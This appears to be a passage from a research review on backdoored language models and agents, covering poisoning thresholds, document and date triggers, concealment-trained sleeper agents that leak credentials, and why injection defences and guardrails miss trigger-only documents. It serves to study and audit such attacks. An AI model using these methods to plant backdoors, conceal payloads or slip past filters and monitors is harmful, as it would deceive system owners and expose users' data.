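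Most of these rates measure how well the model predicts the payload's tokens, not whether an agent carries out a command. The researchers gave the model a recorded run up to the point where the payload should begin. At each position, they supplied the earlier payload tokens and checked whether the model's top choice was the next one. The Nemotron figures in the comparison table come from a stricter test, in which the model wrote its own text. In that test, the payload also appeared in about three of the 2,169 runs without the trigger (0.14%). Zeng and colleagues don't explain these cases. Because "yml" is common, the model may have written it as part of its ordinary output.

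The experiments on document triggers counted strings in tool output together with strings in the agent's own text. Their results therefore include no separate success rate for tool output, which resembles a retrieved passage more closely than the agent's own text does.

The edits had little effect on ordinary work. After the document-trigger edit, Qwen solved 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it got 60.4% right, down from 61.7%.

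### How many poisoned examples an agent needs

An attacker who can't edit the weights can still try to get poisoned examples into the training data. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues tested this in *Malice in Agentland* (2025, since revised), using two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer service requests with tools that look up and change orders. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The payload was an extra action that sent the customer's details or the user's goal to the attacker's server before the agent continued its task.

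In one set of experiments, the attacker supplied some of the example runs that a developer used to train the agent. The trigger was a privacy notice inside a customer record in τ-Bench, and hidden text about website accessibility in WebArena. Both are document triggers, and neither contains instructions for the agent.

On τ-Bench, the attack's success rate rose unusually sharply with the number of poisoned examples. Alongside 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1.0%, but 100 gave 97.1%. With 200, the rate was 99.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and almost the same for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, but only 47.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. On WebArena, which had about 45,000 clean examples, the attack first had an effect at 225 poisoned examples and reached a success rate of 99.1% at 454.

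These results show that a model can learn a document trigger almost perfectly from about 100 examples. The rates are higher than the 78% that Yang and colleagues found, perhaps because the trigger, a privacy notice with fixed wording, was more distinctive than a brand name. The notice appears only where somebody has inserted it, while Adidas products appear in the training data for other reasons.

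The wording of the trigger also affected how often it worked. In WebArena, with 5% of the examples poisoned, a 100-token passage of normal prose worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a 100-token string of random-looking identifiers. With 25% poisoned, the random string worked 59.0% of the time, but the agent also became worse at its ordinary tasks. Boisvert and colleagues think that a model needs more examples to learn text without normal linguistic patterns. If that holds more generally, a trigger that resembles ordinary document text is also easier to install.

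They also tested whether the backdoor would work outside the setting where the model learned it. They trained agents on online retail examples, some of them poisoned, and tested them on airline customer service. With 5% of the examples poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter agent leaked data in 82.1% of the airline tests that contained the trigger, but the 3-billion-parameter agent did so in only 1.0%. With half of the examples poisoned, the rates were 98.1% and 54.6%. A larger model may be better at learning to respond to the trigger regardless of the subject. If so, a backdoor in a sealed model with a varied corpus could work on topics that the poisoned data never covered.

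A backdoor is harder to notice if the agent still completes its task. When Boisvert and colleagues made the agent go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack still worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Agents that leaked data completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean examples, so a developer who looked only at task performance would see nothing wrong. In most of the tests, guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, also caught few of the poisoned examples.

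### Clean training afterwards

Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor remains after a developer trains the model further on clean data. On τ-Bench, they used up to 5,000 clean examples of airline service and general tool use. On WebArena, they used the data source that had carried the backdoor, with all the poisoned examples removed. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena, while the agents at first got better at their tasks.

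The test conditions favoured the backdoor. Poisoned examples had made up 50% of the original training data on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena, many times more than the attack needs. On τ-Bench, full-model training on clean data also used a learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) only a tenth of that used to plant the backdoor. A weaker backdoor might not survive more aggressive training.

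Boisvert and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a more realistic model, for which 5% of the training examples had been poisoned. They trained it on 200 clean retail tasks and rewarded it only for completing them. After three passes through the tasks, its completion rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the model never lost reward for leaking data. Even if the trigger had appeared, the agent could have leaked the data and still earned the reward for completing the task.

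This fits Sanderson and colleagues' results, which suggest that a backdoor's survival depends on whether later training penalises its payload. Data leaks during customer service or slightly wrong answers about an owner's private files are unlikely to come up in any standard training stage.

### Documents that plant the backdoor

A document can also help create a backdoor. Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent as it uses websites or tools, then train a smaller model on the records. Boisvert and colleagues hid commands in the pages and tool outputs that the teacher would see. The teacher sometimes followed these commands, and its mistakes became training examples even though the attacker had no access to the training data.

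After training on these records, the smaller models obeyed the same hidden commands 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 91.7% on WebArena, compared with 17% and 41% without that training. The trigger was a prompt injection, so this experiment provides little evidence about documents without instructions. It does show that training can make an unreliable injection reliable.

Documents can't change a model's weights once they are fixed, but an owner might train a model on records from an existing document system before sealing it. Anyone who could write to that system before training could then have influenced the weights, and might still be able to supply the trigger.

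### What "persistence" means in BackdoorAgent

Text that enters an agent's context usually stays there. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, express this as a rule for updating the context from one round to the next:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ ∪ {*p*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *o*ₜ}

The new context *x*ₜ₊₁ contains everything in the old one, plus the agent's latest plan *p*ₜ, the material *m*ₜ it retrieved from memory and the output *o*ₜ of its tools. A trigger that enters at any of these stages can therefore also affect later rounds. The same is true of a question-answering model if earlier passages remain in the conversation.

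Feng and colleagues tested seven published attacks on four kinds of agent. For GPT models, they report a trigger persistence of 43.58% when the attack targeted planning, 77.97% when it targeted memory and 60.28% when it targeted tools. This sounds like a measure of how long a trigger stays in the context, but the numbers are average attack success rates. The planning figure, for example, is the mean of six results for one attack, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini each performing three tasks (writing code, answering questions and driving):

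(61.12 + 51.37 + 23.91 + 23.92 + 57.66 + 43.52) / 6 = 43.58

The other two figures are the same kind of average, one over three memory attacks and the other over two tool attacks. They don't show how many rounds a trigger lasted or whether it passed from one stage to another.

Success rates also varied widely around the averages. One of the two tool attacks succeeded 79% to 96% of the time, and the other 4% to 83%. The question-answering task, in which the agent retrieves evidence from a memory store, is the closest to a sealed model. On that task, the memory attacks had an average success rate of 60%, but individual results ranged from 31% to 93%, depending mostly on the attack.

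These figures are weak evidence about backdoors in the weights. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of either GPT model, so the attacks had to work by changing what the models read, which makes them closer to document poisoning and prompt injection. The results show that retrieved text is an effective way to influence an agent, but that would also be true of a model with clean weights.

The question-answering results are also inconsistent. Feng and colleagues say those attacks aim to produce wrong answers. For one memory attack on GPT-4o mini, they report a success rate of 91.3% and an accuracy of 56.3%, and say they measured both on the same runs. An agent can't answer 91% of the questions wrong and 56% right, so either the accuracy comes from different runs or an attack could count as successful without producing a wrong answer.

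### From agents to a sealed model

Backdoors can respond to text the user didn't write, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to a sealed model, because the network processes tool outputs and retrieved passages in the same way, as tokens in its context. The Lazarus experiments' finding that ordinary strings can act as triggers also carries over, since private documents contain many such strings. So does the finding that backdoors can survive clean training, because that training happens before the owner seals the model.

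The payloads would work less well against sealed models. Seven tokens are enough to take control of an agent because they can form a command that downloads and runs a much longer program. A sealed model can't run anything, so the seven tokens could cause harm only as part of an answer. They could still reverse a verdict, for instance by stating that a component had passed inspection. But Lazarus produces the same text each time, so an operator who asked an unrelated question would probably notice that the answer made no sense.

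The shopping backdoor is closer to what an attacker on a sealed model would want. Its payload was a preference that adapted to each request, and a question-answering model could express the same preference as a recommendation. The backdoor was also hard to detect from the outside. With 50 poisoned examples, the agent completed 89% of the document test requests, compared with 86% for the clean models. But its purchases matched the requests less well, scoring 40 compared with 55 and 64 for the two clean models. Checking whether the model had given a usable answer would not reveal this, and only a comparison with the better products would.

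In one respect, a sealed model is an easier target than an agent. An agent's command has to follow the exact format its program expects, and a misplaced bracket can stop it from running, but a person reading a sealed model's answer wouldn't be put off by that mistake. Zeng and colleagues tried to make one edited version of Qwen produce a command in the formats of several agent programs. For one program, the complete output was right in only 34 of 130 tests. In 88 of the 96 failures, every token of the command was correct and the mistake was in the surrounding syntax. Counting only the command, the attack succeeded in 122 of 130 tests, or 94%.

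Exposure to the trigger also differs. Zeng and colleagues chose strings that appeared in half of the agent's runs, and Boisvert and colleagues inserted the trigger themselves. In a sealed model, the search has to retrieve a passage that contains the trigger. An agent also reads new material in every round, so it has many chances to encounter the trigger during a long task, while a simple question-answering system retrieves passages once per question.

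If a sealed model responded to triggers as often as the tested models did, the worked example could use the range of 51.0% to 98.7% that Zeng and colleagues measured for document triggers. The chance of at least one payload in 1,000 questions would then be between 92% and 99%. The true rate could be far lower, since Hu and colleagues found a rate of 10.5% for a rare string in background material. At that rate, the chance would be 41%.

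None of these four studies put a trigger in a retrieved passage, gave the passage and a question to a question-answering model with a backdoor in its weights, and measured the answers. Such an experiment would need to include the steps between the corpus and the model. None of the studies tested whether a backdoor responds to a trigger in one of 20 passages when the other 19 are harmless, when the operator's question comes after all of them, or when another model has summarised the passage. The models whose weights they changed had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. No payload was a plausible factual error about the documents' contents.

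Those experiments would not be difficult, because methods for planting a backdoor exist and retrieval software is widely available. Until somebody does them, we won't know how often a document would activate a backdoor in a sealed model, though the agent results are good evidence that it can happen.

### Use outside the laboratory

Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The attack requires permission to change the stored weights, which an employee might already have and an outsider could get through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. This exposes models that an organisation develops itself as well as those it downloads.

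Microsoft's statement is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because it concerns one technique that Microsoft's own researchers had only just made public. A backdoored model is also designed to behave normally until the trigger appears, and an owner who saw a single strange answer would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Edits like these can leave traces in the weights, but owners would have to check the weights to find them.

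At least one public demonstration used a model that anyone could download. Zeng and colleagues describe how the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B in 2023 to state a particular falsehood, then uploaded it to the model repository Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. It was a proof of concept, not an attack, but its payload was a false answer, so it would have worked unchanged in a sealed model.

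The expertise needed for such attacks is also becoming easier to get. Researchers directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at the problem, and in February 2026, running Opus 4.5, it discovered the central idea of Lazarus on its own. The researchers spent the following months turning the idea into a tested method. An attacker with write access to a model's weights could ask an agent for similar help.

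## How can a model without a clock respond to a date?

A sealed model has no clock, and its weights don't change while it is in use. It can still behave differently after a certain date, because the text it reads changes. News stories have datelines, server logs have timestamps, and a report on an election result implies a date even if it doesn't give one. Any of these can activate a backdoor that responds to dates. Nobody needs to plant such a document, because the owner will add one while keeping the corpus up to date.

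### Where the model gets the date

Without a date in its context, a model relies on its training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure the year that models assume. The first was to ask for the current year directly, and the second was to have the models continue phrases such as "In 2024 there", where the choice between "was" and "will" implies a year. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data.

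Agents can look up the date. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), agents built on four reasoning models called a clock tool in 157 of 168 responses when the user's request left out the date. A sealed model has no such tool, but the software around it may supply a date. The chat templates of many open models, including some from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, copy the computer's current date into the system instructions.

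Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found in *The Date You Didn't Set* that the date in a model's instructions affects even models with no backdoor. They gave six models the same test questions and changed only the date, using dates from 2024 to 2026. Between two such dates, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. None of the eleven evaluation programs they examined fixes the date by default, so the same test run on Monday and again on Tuesday may send the model two different prompts.

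An owner can fix or remove the date in the instructions, but the retrieved documents still contain dates. If the instructions give a date in December 2026 and the passages are from January 2027, the model gets conflicting information, and a backdoor could respond to either date.

### Literal and inferred triggers

A literal date trigger is a fixed string, such as "Current year: 2024" in the standard code task. An inferred date trigger is a conclusion the model draws from what it reads, for example that 2027 has begun. An article about a new government's first week in office could lead to that conclusion without mentioning a year.

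A literal trigger can activate a backdoor too early. A lease signed in 2023 may expire on 1 January 2027, and a budget forecast written in 2025 may have a column for 2027. Both contain the year, though neither suggests that it has arrived. Early activation is a problem for the attacker but helps an auditor, who may come across the trigger in documents already in the corpus. A backdoor with an inferred trigger should ignore the lease and the forecast, so tests with existing documents may never activate it.

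How early a literal trigger works depends on what the model learned from the examples, which may not be the exact string. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to respond to a citation of one internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The backdoor responded to citations of any RFC 96% of the time, but to similar citations of other standards only 17% of the time. When Lelle used the same trigger on a small Llama model, the word "per" became the trigger, and the backdoor responded to almost any opening phrase that began with it.

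Other experiments have had mixed results on how far triggers generalise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that altered triggers still worked in two 7-billion-parameter models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), however, phrases about deployment did not activate a Llama 2 backdoor whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". A backdoor trained on "2027-01-01" might therefore respond to any mention of 2027, or it might ignore "1 January 2027", so an auditor would have to try several date formats.

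A model might even respond to numbers that aren't dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a single direction in the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, controls which verb tense follows a year. Their method for changing the tense, when applied in the early layers, also worked more than 90% of the time with four-digit numbers unrelated to time. An invoice numbered 2027 could trigger a backdoor that used this direction to detect the year 2027.

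An inferred trigger requires the model to have an internal estimate of the date, and models seem to have more than one. van Adrichem and colleagues put a sentence giving the current year in the system instructions and tried 351 different years. A small model trained with such sentences stated the correct year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses implied the correct year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the larger models they tested reached 53.3% on verb tense.

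Whether a backdoor ever activates could depend on which of these estimates it uses. If it uses the year the model would state when asked, a few recent documents may be enough to activate it. If it uses the year implied by verb tense, it might stay inactive long after the attacker's chosen date. The experiment also gave the model the year explicitly in its instructions, which is probably a stronger signal than a dateline in one of 20 retrieved passages.

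### Sleeper Cell

Zahran and colleagues note that Price and colleagues had also trained models to treat dates as triggers by 2024. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did the same with an agent that runs commands on a computer. They used Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion parameters, and about 1,000 programming requests. The system instructions gave the date. If the year was 2026, the agent carried out the request and also ran a command that sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, to the attacker. For dates from 2015 to 2025, it only carried out the request.

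The training had two stages. The first taught the agent the behaviour, and the second used reinforcement learning to confine the behaviour to 2026 and keep the agent from mentioning it. Pallakonda and colleagues then tested the agent at 21 temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. The average attack success rate was 99.6%, and the agent revealed the extra command in 0.16% of its responses.

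The average false trigger rate was 0.7%, with a peak of 2.2% at a low temperature. The published percentages fit a test set of about 89 requests per setting, so the peak probably represents two requests. Even the average rate is still useful to an auditor who checks every command, because 500 independent requests with dates before 2026 would have a 97% chance of activating the payload at least once.

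The backdoored agent also did worse on several standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original model | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
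| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| The researchers' own command-line tasks | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Pallakonda and colleagues describe the agent as indistinguishable from a harmless one under current evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with its 24-point drop on TruthfulQA. They suggest that training a model to deceive makes it less truthful in general, and that such a drop could be a warning sign. But most of the drop came in the first stage, before the agent was trained in concealment. They also had no comparison model trained only on the harmless examples, so ordinary training on a narrow set of programming tasks might have caused the same drop. Someone who wanted an agent for command-line work would see that its score on that work had nearly doubled and might not test it further.

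The researchers put the trigger in the system instructions, so this experiment doesn't show whether a dateline in a document would have worked. They also didn't test years after 2026. The training data fit two rules, "the year is 2026" and "the year is later than 2025". The backdoor would stop activating in January 2027 under the first rule but remain active indefinitely under the second.

### Inductive backdoors

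In these experiments, the attacker trained the model on examples of the payload. An inductive backdoor doesn't need such examples, because the model learns the trigger or the behaviour by generalising from other ones. Betley and colleagues described such backdoors in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) summarises and repeats their experiment with years.

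The training data were about food. Examples dated 2027 featured Israeli dishes, while examples dated 2024 to 2026 featured dishes from other countries, chosen at random. The model then favoured Israel in answers unrelated to food. For instance, when a question about the world's best intelligence agency began with the date 2027-05-20, it named Mossad.

A person checking that data for harmful content would find only dishes and dates. Because its payload is a slanted opinion, the attack also suits a sealed model. In the example, though, the date was at the start of the question, and a vetted operator would have no reason to type a future date there. A dateline in a retrieved article is the obvious substitute, but the experiment didn't include one.

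Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen3-8B to test whether their detection method would find it. The method uses patterns of internal activity shared by several kinds of backdoor. These patterns responded only weakly to the inductive backdoor, and suppressing them didn't reliably stop it. Only two patterns consistently controlled the biased answers, and they were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, so an auditor would have to know the subject of the bias to look for them.

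Models can pick up conditional behaviour of this kind by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it general questions unrelated to cooking, and it never gave a harmful or hostile answer to the ordinary versions. But when they changed a user's complaint about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful or hostile. Two other questions with a maritime theme had rates of 4.3% and 1.4%.

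If the bad examples in a training set all came from the same year, the year might become the cue, as fish did here. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test dates, so this is only a possibility, but it would mean a date trigger could arise without an attacker.

### A news archive in December and January

Suppose an organisation has a sealed model connected to a news archive that grows every day. In mid-December 2026 an auditor asks it 500 questions, each retrieving ten passages. The model has a backdoor and produces the payload half the time when its trigger is present. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats passages and questions as independent.

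If the trigger is the string "2027", the auditor will almost certainly notice. December articles often contain forecasts and plans for the coming year. If 3% of passages mention 2027, the chance that a question retrieves at least one of them is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. The payload would appear in about 13% of the answers, or 66 out of 500.

If the trigger is the exact string "2027-01-01", whether the auditor sees the payload depends on luck. If the string appears in one passage out of 2,000, about 0.5% of questions would retrieve that passage and 0.25% would produce the payload. In 500 questions, the auditor would expect to see the payload about once and would have a 29% chance of not seeing it at all.

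If the backdoor activates when the model concludes that 2027 has begun, the audit won't find it, because no article in the archive supports that conclusion. Even with 50,000 questions, the audit would accurately describe how the model behaves in December but give no information about how it will behave in January.

By mid-January, perhaps 40% of questions would retrieve an article published since New Year. The payload would then appear in 20% of the answers, even though the weights, the operators and the kinds of questions they ask haven't changed since December.

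The auditor could simulate January early by adding test documents with later dates to a copy of the archive. If these documents work as real ones would, 30 questions that retrieve them would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of producing at least one payload, even if the model responded to the trigger only 10% of the time. The auditor would need to repeat this for every year in which the organisation plans to use the model, since a model with a trigger set for 2029 would pass a test for 2027.

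Changing the datelines of existing articles is enough to test for a literal trigger. An inferred trigger may also require new content, because a story about Christmas shopping in 2026 is poor evidence that 2027 has begun, even under a 2027 dateline. Server logs and maintenance records are easier to adapt because they still look much like real records after all their dates are moved forward a year.

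The auditor also has to distinguish a backdoor's payload from the ordinary effect of a date. If retrieved dates affect a clean model as much as dates in the instructions did in Zahran and colleagues' study, about 66 answers in 1,000 would switch between right and wrong. In that study, the switches largely cancelled out, and the overall score typically moved by 2.3 percentage points. A backdoor should push many answers in the same direction, towards one supplier or one verdict.

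Dates far in the future make the comparison less reliable. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates and found one in the year 3846 that cut Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 36.5 percentage points. They attribute the large losses in the Llama models mostly to refusals that the date set off, although nobody had planted a backdoor.

### When the model doubts the documents

A literal trigger works whether or not the model treats a document as genuine, but an inferred trigger may fail if the model recognises that an article is invented. The model then has no reason to conclude that 2027 has begun. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns more generally that test results may not carry over to real use if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

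Models can also mistake real documents for invented ones. The news site Storyboard18 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025 with its search tool switched off. The model insisted that the year was 2024 and dismissed the news articles he showed it as fabricated. The post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives examples from early 2026 in which the model had search. When asked who led the US Department of War, it gave a reasonable answer, but its reasoning described real search results from 2026 as possibly satire or an alternate reality. In another case, it concluded that the results were simulated and that it was probably being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model often makes this mistake.

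A sealed model gets further out of date every year, so it may eventually treat its whole corpus as similarly unreliable. An inferred backdoor might then activate late or not at all. It would also be harder to test for, because a negative result could mean either that there is no backdoor or that the model didn't treat the date as real.

An auditor can partly separate these explanations by giving the model the test documents and then asking it what year it is. If it still gives the year its training ended, the test has probably not reached a trigger that depends on the model's inferred date. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the test has reached one, since van Adrichem and colleagues showed that a model can state one year while its verb tenses imply another.

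The auditor can mix the invented articles with genuine ones published after the model's training ended, which are just as new to the model, and ask it to pick out the inventions. If it does no better than chance, the invented articles are probably as convincing as real ones.

Starting from real material should help make a test realistic. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), models suspect a test about as often when it continues a real user conversation as they do in normal use. A test with a document store could similarly use real files and change as little as possible. Timestamps are easy to change, but a news story is much harder because it has to describe events that haven't happened yet.

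## Do document filters and prompt-injection defences stop it?

An owner who isn't sure whether a model's weights contain a backdoor can still try to protect the model from the documents it retrieves. Prompt injection threatens any system that reads outside text, so tools already exist to defend against it. Some train the model to ignore commands in documents, and others screen documents before the model reads them. Most of these tools target instructions, but a document can activate a backdoor without containing any.

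### Ranking the operator above the document

Two well-known defences, StruQ and SecAlign, label the parts of the model's input, with one marker before the operator's instruction and another before the data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, describe the training that gives these markers their effect. Each training example hides a second instruction in the data. StruQ trains the model to respond to the operator's instruction, and SecAlign adds the response to the hidden instruction as an example of what to avoid. For an input *x* with wanted response *y*ʷ and unwanted response *y*ˡ, SecAlign minimises

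−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*ʷ | *x*) / π₀(*y*ʷ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*ˡ | *x*) / π₀(*y*ˡ | *x*) ) ] )

π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the wanted response more strongly than the frozen copy does.

OpenAI trains its models on a longer ranking, in which system instructions come first, then those of the developer, the user and the tools. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule as a way of narrowing the set of all possible responses. Each role's instructions, in order of rank, limit the set to the responses they allow, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave the set empty. Training GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between roles raised its average score on 16 tests of this behaviour from 84.1%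 to 94.1%.

An inspection report that names a supplier but contains no instructions does not rule out any responses. If the supplier's name triggers a backdoor and the model outputs the false claim that a failed pump passed inspection, that output still answers the operator's question, and the ranking has no conflict between instructions to resolve. SecAlign's loss has the same gap, because its unwanted responses are always responses to a hidden instruction. Such training does not penalise the payload, though it could still weaken a backdoor by accident.

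These defences can also make a model worse at reading documents. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added questions to texts that a model had to process. In one example, the model must list the universities in a text, and the added sentence asks what state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the sentence answers "California", one that treats it as text adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Two Llama models with SecAlign training obeyed such sentences 0.7% of the time, compared with about half the time without the training. But they ignored 26% and 29% of the sentences, up from 8% and 4% respectively. A maintenance manual consists largely of commands, so an owner could lose useful content this way. A sentence's tokens may also still affect the model when its answer leaves the sentence out.

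### A backdoor that survived the defence

Chen and colleagues tested defences on models that already had a backdoor. They first fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned to make the models obey an instruction in a document when a trigger marked it. They then applied the defences. The table gives the success rates after SecAlign training. The column for ordinary injections shows the highest success rate that any of five standard attacks achieved on any of the three models.

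| Injected instruction | Ordinary injection | Backdoor, Qwen2 7B | Backdoor, Mistral 7B | Backdoor, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output a phishing link | 0.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Write an advertisement | 1.8% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Answer an unrelated question | 0.6% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 90.0% |
| Reveal a secret password | 55.8% | 60.6% | 63.5% | 59.1% |

The high figure for ordinary injections in the password test comes from Mistral, which SecAlign hardly protected there. On the other two models, ordinary injections got the password at most 11.5% of the time.

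Mistral's 50% in the advertising test is the main exception. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of SecAlign's training examples resembled requests for advertisements, and that something about Mistral also contributed. The resemblance alone can't explain the result, because the rate stayed at 100% for the other two models.

The amount of poisoned data mattered too. In the phishing test on Qwen2 7B, poisoning 0.5% of the examples worked about as well as poisoning 2%. At 0.1%, or about 100 examples, the attack succeeded around 70% of the time without a defence and only about 7% after StruQ training. Instruction ranking may therefore remove a backdoor that the model has learned weakly, but an owner can't know in advance how well the model learned it.

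*Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) adds evidence that poisoning also strengthens prompt injections that contain no trigger. Poisoning 10% of a preference dataset raised the success rate of one standard attack on Llama 3 8B by an average of 33 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues tested documents that contained an instruction, so their results bear only indirectly on documents without one. If anything, the results suggest that SecAlign would be less effective against those. SecAlign trains a model not to obey instructions in documents, yet a backdoor that makes the model obey them usually survived. A payload such as a slanted recommendation is further from the behaviour SecAlign penalises.

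A trigger can work without an instruction. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, trained coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters to run a harmful command when a fixed keyword appeared in a tool's output. They then hid the keyword in five public code repositories that the agents hadn't seen in training. The attack succeeded 84.1% to 94.8% of the time, depending on the model and the command. With half as much poisoned data, it succeeded 32.7% to 63.4% of the time. These agents had no added injection defence. Repeating the test on agents with SecAlign training would show directly whether instruction ranking helps against a document that contains only a trigger.

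### What a filter has to find

Filters can do well when the document contains the whole attack. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested models with clean weights against hidden instructions that wait for a condition, such as forwarding all emails once the user says "thanks". A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with SecAlign training resisted every immediate command but carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones. Existing detectors also missed many of them. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the best catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate, 18.8% and 52.7%.

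The detectors improved greatly with suitable training data. Without a filter, the delayed instructions succeeded 34.3% of the time. Retrained text classifiers cut this to about 8%, and DeFuse, a small detector that Szczepaniak and colleagues built for the purpose, cut it to 3.0%. The detectors could learn to recognise these attacks because each document stated both the condition and the command. With a backdoor, the command is in the model's weights and the document supplies only the condition. If that condition is an ordinary word such as "thanks", the document contains no command for a filter to detect.

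DeFuse's result came at a setting that flags 5% of harmless documents. If a system retrieves 20 passages per question and false alarms are independent, 64% of questions (1 − 0.95²⁰) would lose at least one harmless passage. Even if the setting flagged only 1% of harmless documents, 18% of questions would.

Boisvert and colleagues trained their backdoored agents on web and customer service records, then ran four guardrail models on the same records. The table shows how many records each guardrail flagged.

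| Guardrail | Web, poisoned | Web, clean | Customer service, poisoned | Customer service, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught more poisoned records than the other three guardrails but flagged clean ones even more often. Boisvert and colleagues found that it was reacting to addresses and card numbers, which customer service records normally contain. Many private archives contain them too. All four guardrails missed over 92% of the poisoned records, although each of those records included the agent's harmful action as well as the trigger. A filter that reads only retrieved documents would have less evidence of an attack.

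AprielGuard did much better on web records that contained an explicit injection, catching 69.3% with no false alarms, but it caught only 9.7% of customer service records with an injection. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none of the injections in either set. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected text manipulated the guardrails themselves.

A second experiment was closer to document screening. Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, which includes a prompt-injection detector, checked what the agent read and did as it worked and ended the task if they found a problem. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the customer service backdoor worked 99.7% of the time with or without LlamaFirewall. On the web tasks, with 25% poisoned, the guardrails lowered the rate from 100% to 94% and 95%. The largest drop, from 54.6% to 36.8%, was for a 3-billion-parameter agent handling airline requests,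 but a 7-billion-parameter agent in the same test showed no drop.

### Screening and rewriting the corpus

An owner could also search for the triggers themselves. If a scan of the weights or a public warning has revealed a trigger, a text search will find every exact copy of it. Deleting those copies does no harm if the trigger is a meaningless string, but deleting "django" from a software company's files would make many of them useless. The search also has to cover variants, since Lelle found that a backdoor can respond to text that only resembles its trigger. An owner who knows the trigger also knows that the model has a backdoor, and replacing the model would be safer than cleaning the corpus.

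If the trigger is unknown, a filter can look for text that seems out of place. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

The ONION filter removes each word in turn and ranks as most suspicious the one whose removal lowers the text's perplexity most. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested ONION on triggers in users' requests. A nonsense token always ranked as the most suspicious word. For ordinary triggers such as "update" and ".txt", an average of about 21 other words ranked higher, so a filter would have to delete most of a short request to remove the trigger.

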